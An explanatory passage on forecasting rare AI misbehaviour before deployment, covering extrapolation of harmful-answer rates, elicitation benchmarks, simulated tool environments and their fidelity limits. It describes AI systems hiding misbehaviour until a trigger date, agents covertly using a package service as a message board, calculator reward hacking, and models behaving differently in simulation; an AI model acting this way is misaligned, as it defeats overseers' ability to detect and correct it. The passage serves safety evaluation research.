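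*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare behaviour from a small sample. A request that the model usually refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and the researchers measured this chance for each of several hundred requests. The highest chances tend to rise along a regular curve as the number of requests grows, so they fitted the curve to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecast of the highest chance was too low about a third of the time.

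This makes small samples far more informative, but it shows only how likely the behaviour is, and operators also want to see examples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for producing typical examples of rare behaviour without waiting for them to occur. The researchers generated a billion short replies from a small model to learn what real examples looked like. Then they tried to make the model misbehave more often, for instance by changing its instructions or retraining it. The methods that needed little computation produced examples that were unlike the real ones. The most faithful method was to retrain the model on real examples, but finding those took a very large number of samples. No method was both efficient and faithful, even for replies of at most 50 tokens.

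All these methods treat misbehaviour as something that happens by chance, for example in one run out of 10,000. An AI that was waiting for a particular date, or for control of a particular machine, would behave well in every run until that condition was met. No number of runs would reveal the problem unless at least one of them met the condition.

The operators can also simplify the surroundings. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test system for customer-service agents that completes 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. It caught agents that failed to use their tools properly and a misconfigured server. To keep the system simple and safe, its designers replaced any tool that could change something with an imitation that returns made-up replies in the right format, so it can't test delays, lasting changes to stored data or side effects.

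Those omissions would have hidden much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. If the package service had been an imitation that returned standard replies and stored nothing, the agents could not have used it as a message board, and they would have looked harmless.

### The dilemma of fidelity

Williams and colleagues describe a dilemma in simulating an agent that uses tools. Rebuilding the exact state of every system the agent might use is often infeasible, but letting the agent act on the real systems can cause the harm the test was meant to forecast.

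One study simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a second language model to invent the tools' responses. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past responses, and some network services in read-only form. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. It failed only 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation was made without the extra material, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it was made with all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

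This is a good result for today's agents, but it may not hold for a much more capable one. The original session helps less when the new agent takes a different path, which a superintelligence would presumably do often. A session that looks real to a language model can also still give the wrong forecast. The read-only services raise an older worry, since OpenAI's package service was also meant only for fetching things.

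Errors in the simulated surroundings matter less when people can correct them later. OpenAI released the model, counted the cases of calculator hacking, and found that its forecast had been 21 times too low. Operators who made the same mistake about a superintelligence might not be able to undo it.

Making either the simulated world or the copy of the AI more accurate improves the forecast, but a more accurate copy also brings in more of the original's dangers. A weaker copy is safer but may never attempt what the original would. Operators can copy a program exactly in seconds but can only approximate the world, so they are most likely to build a simulation containing an AI as dangerous as the original, which may behave differently there than it would outside.
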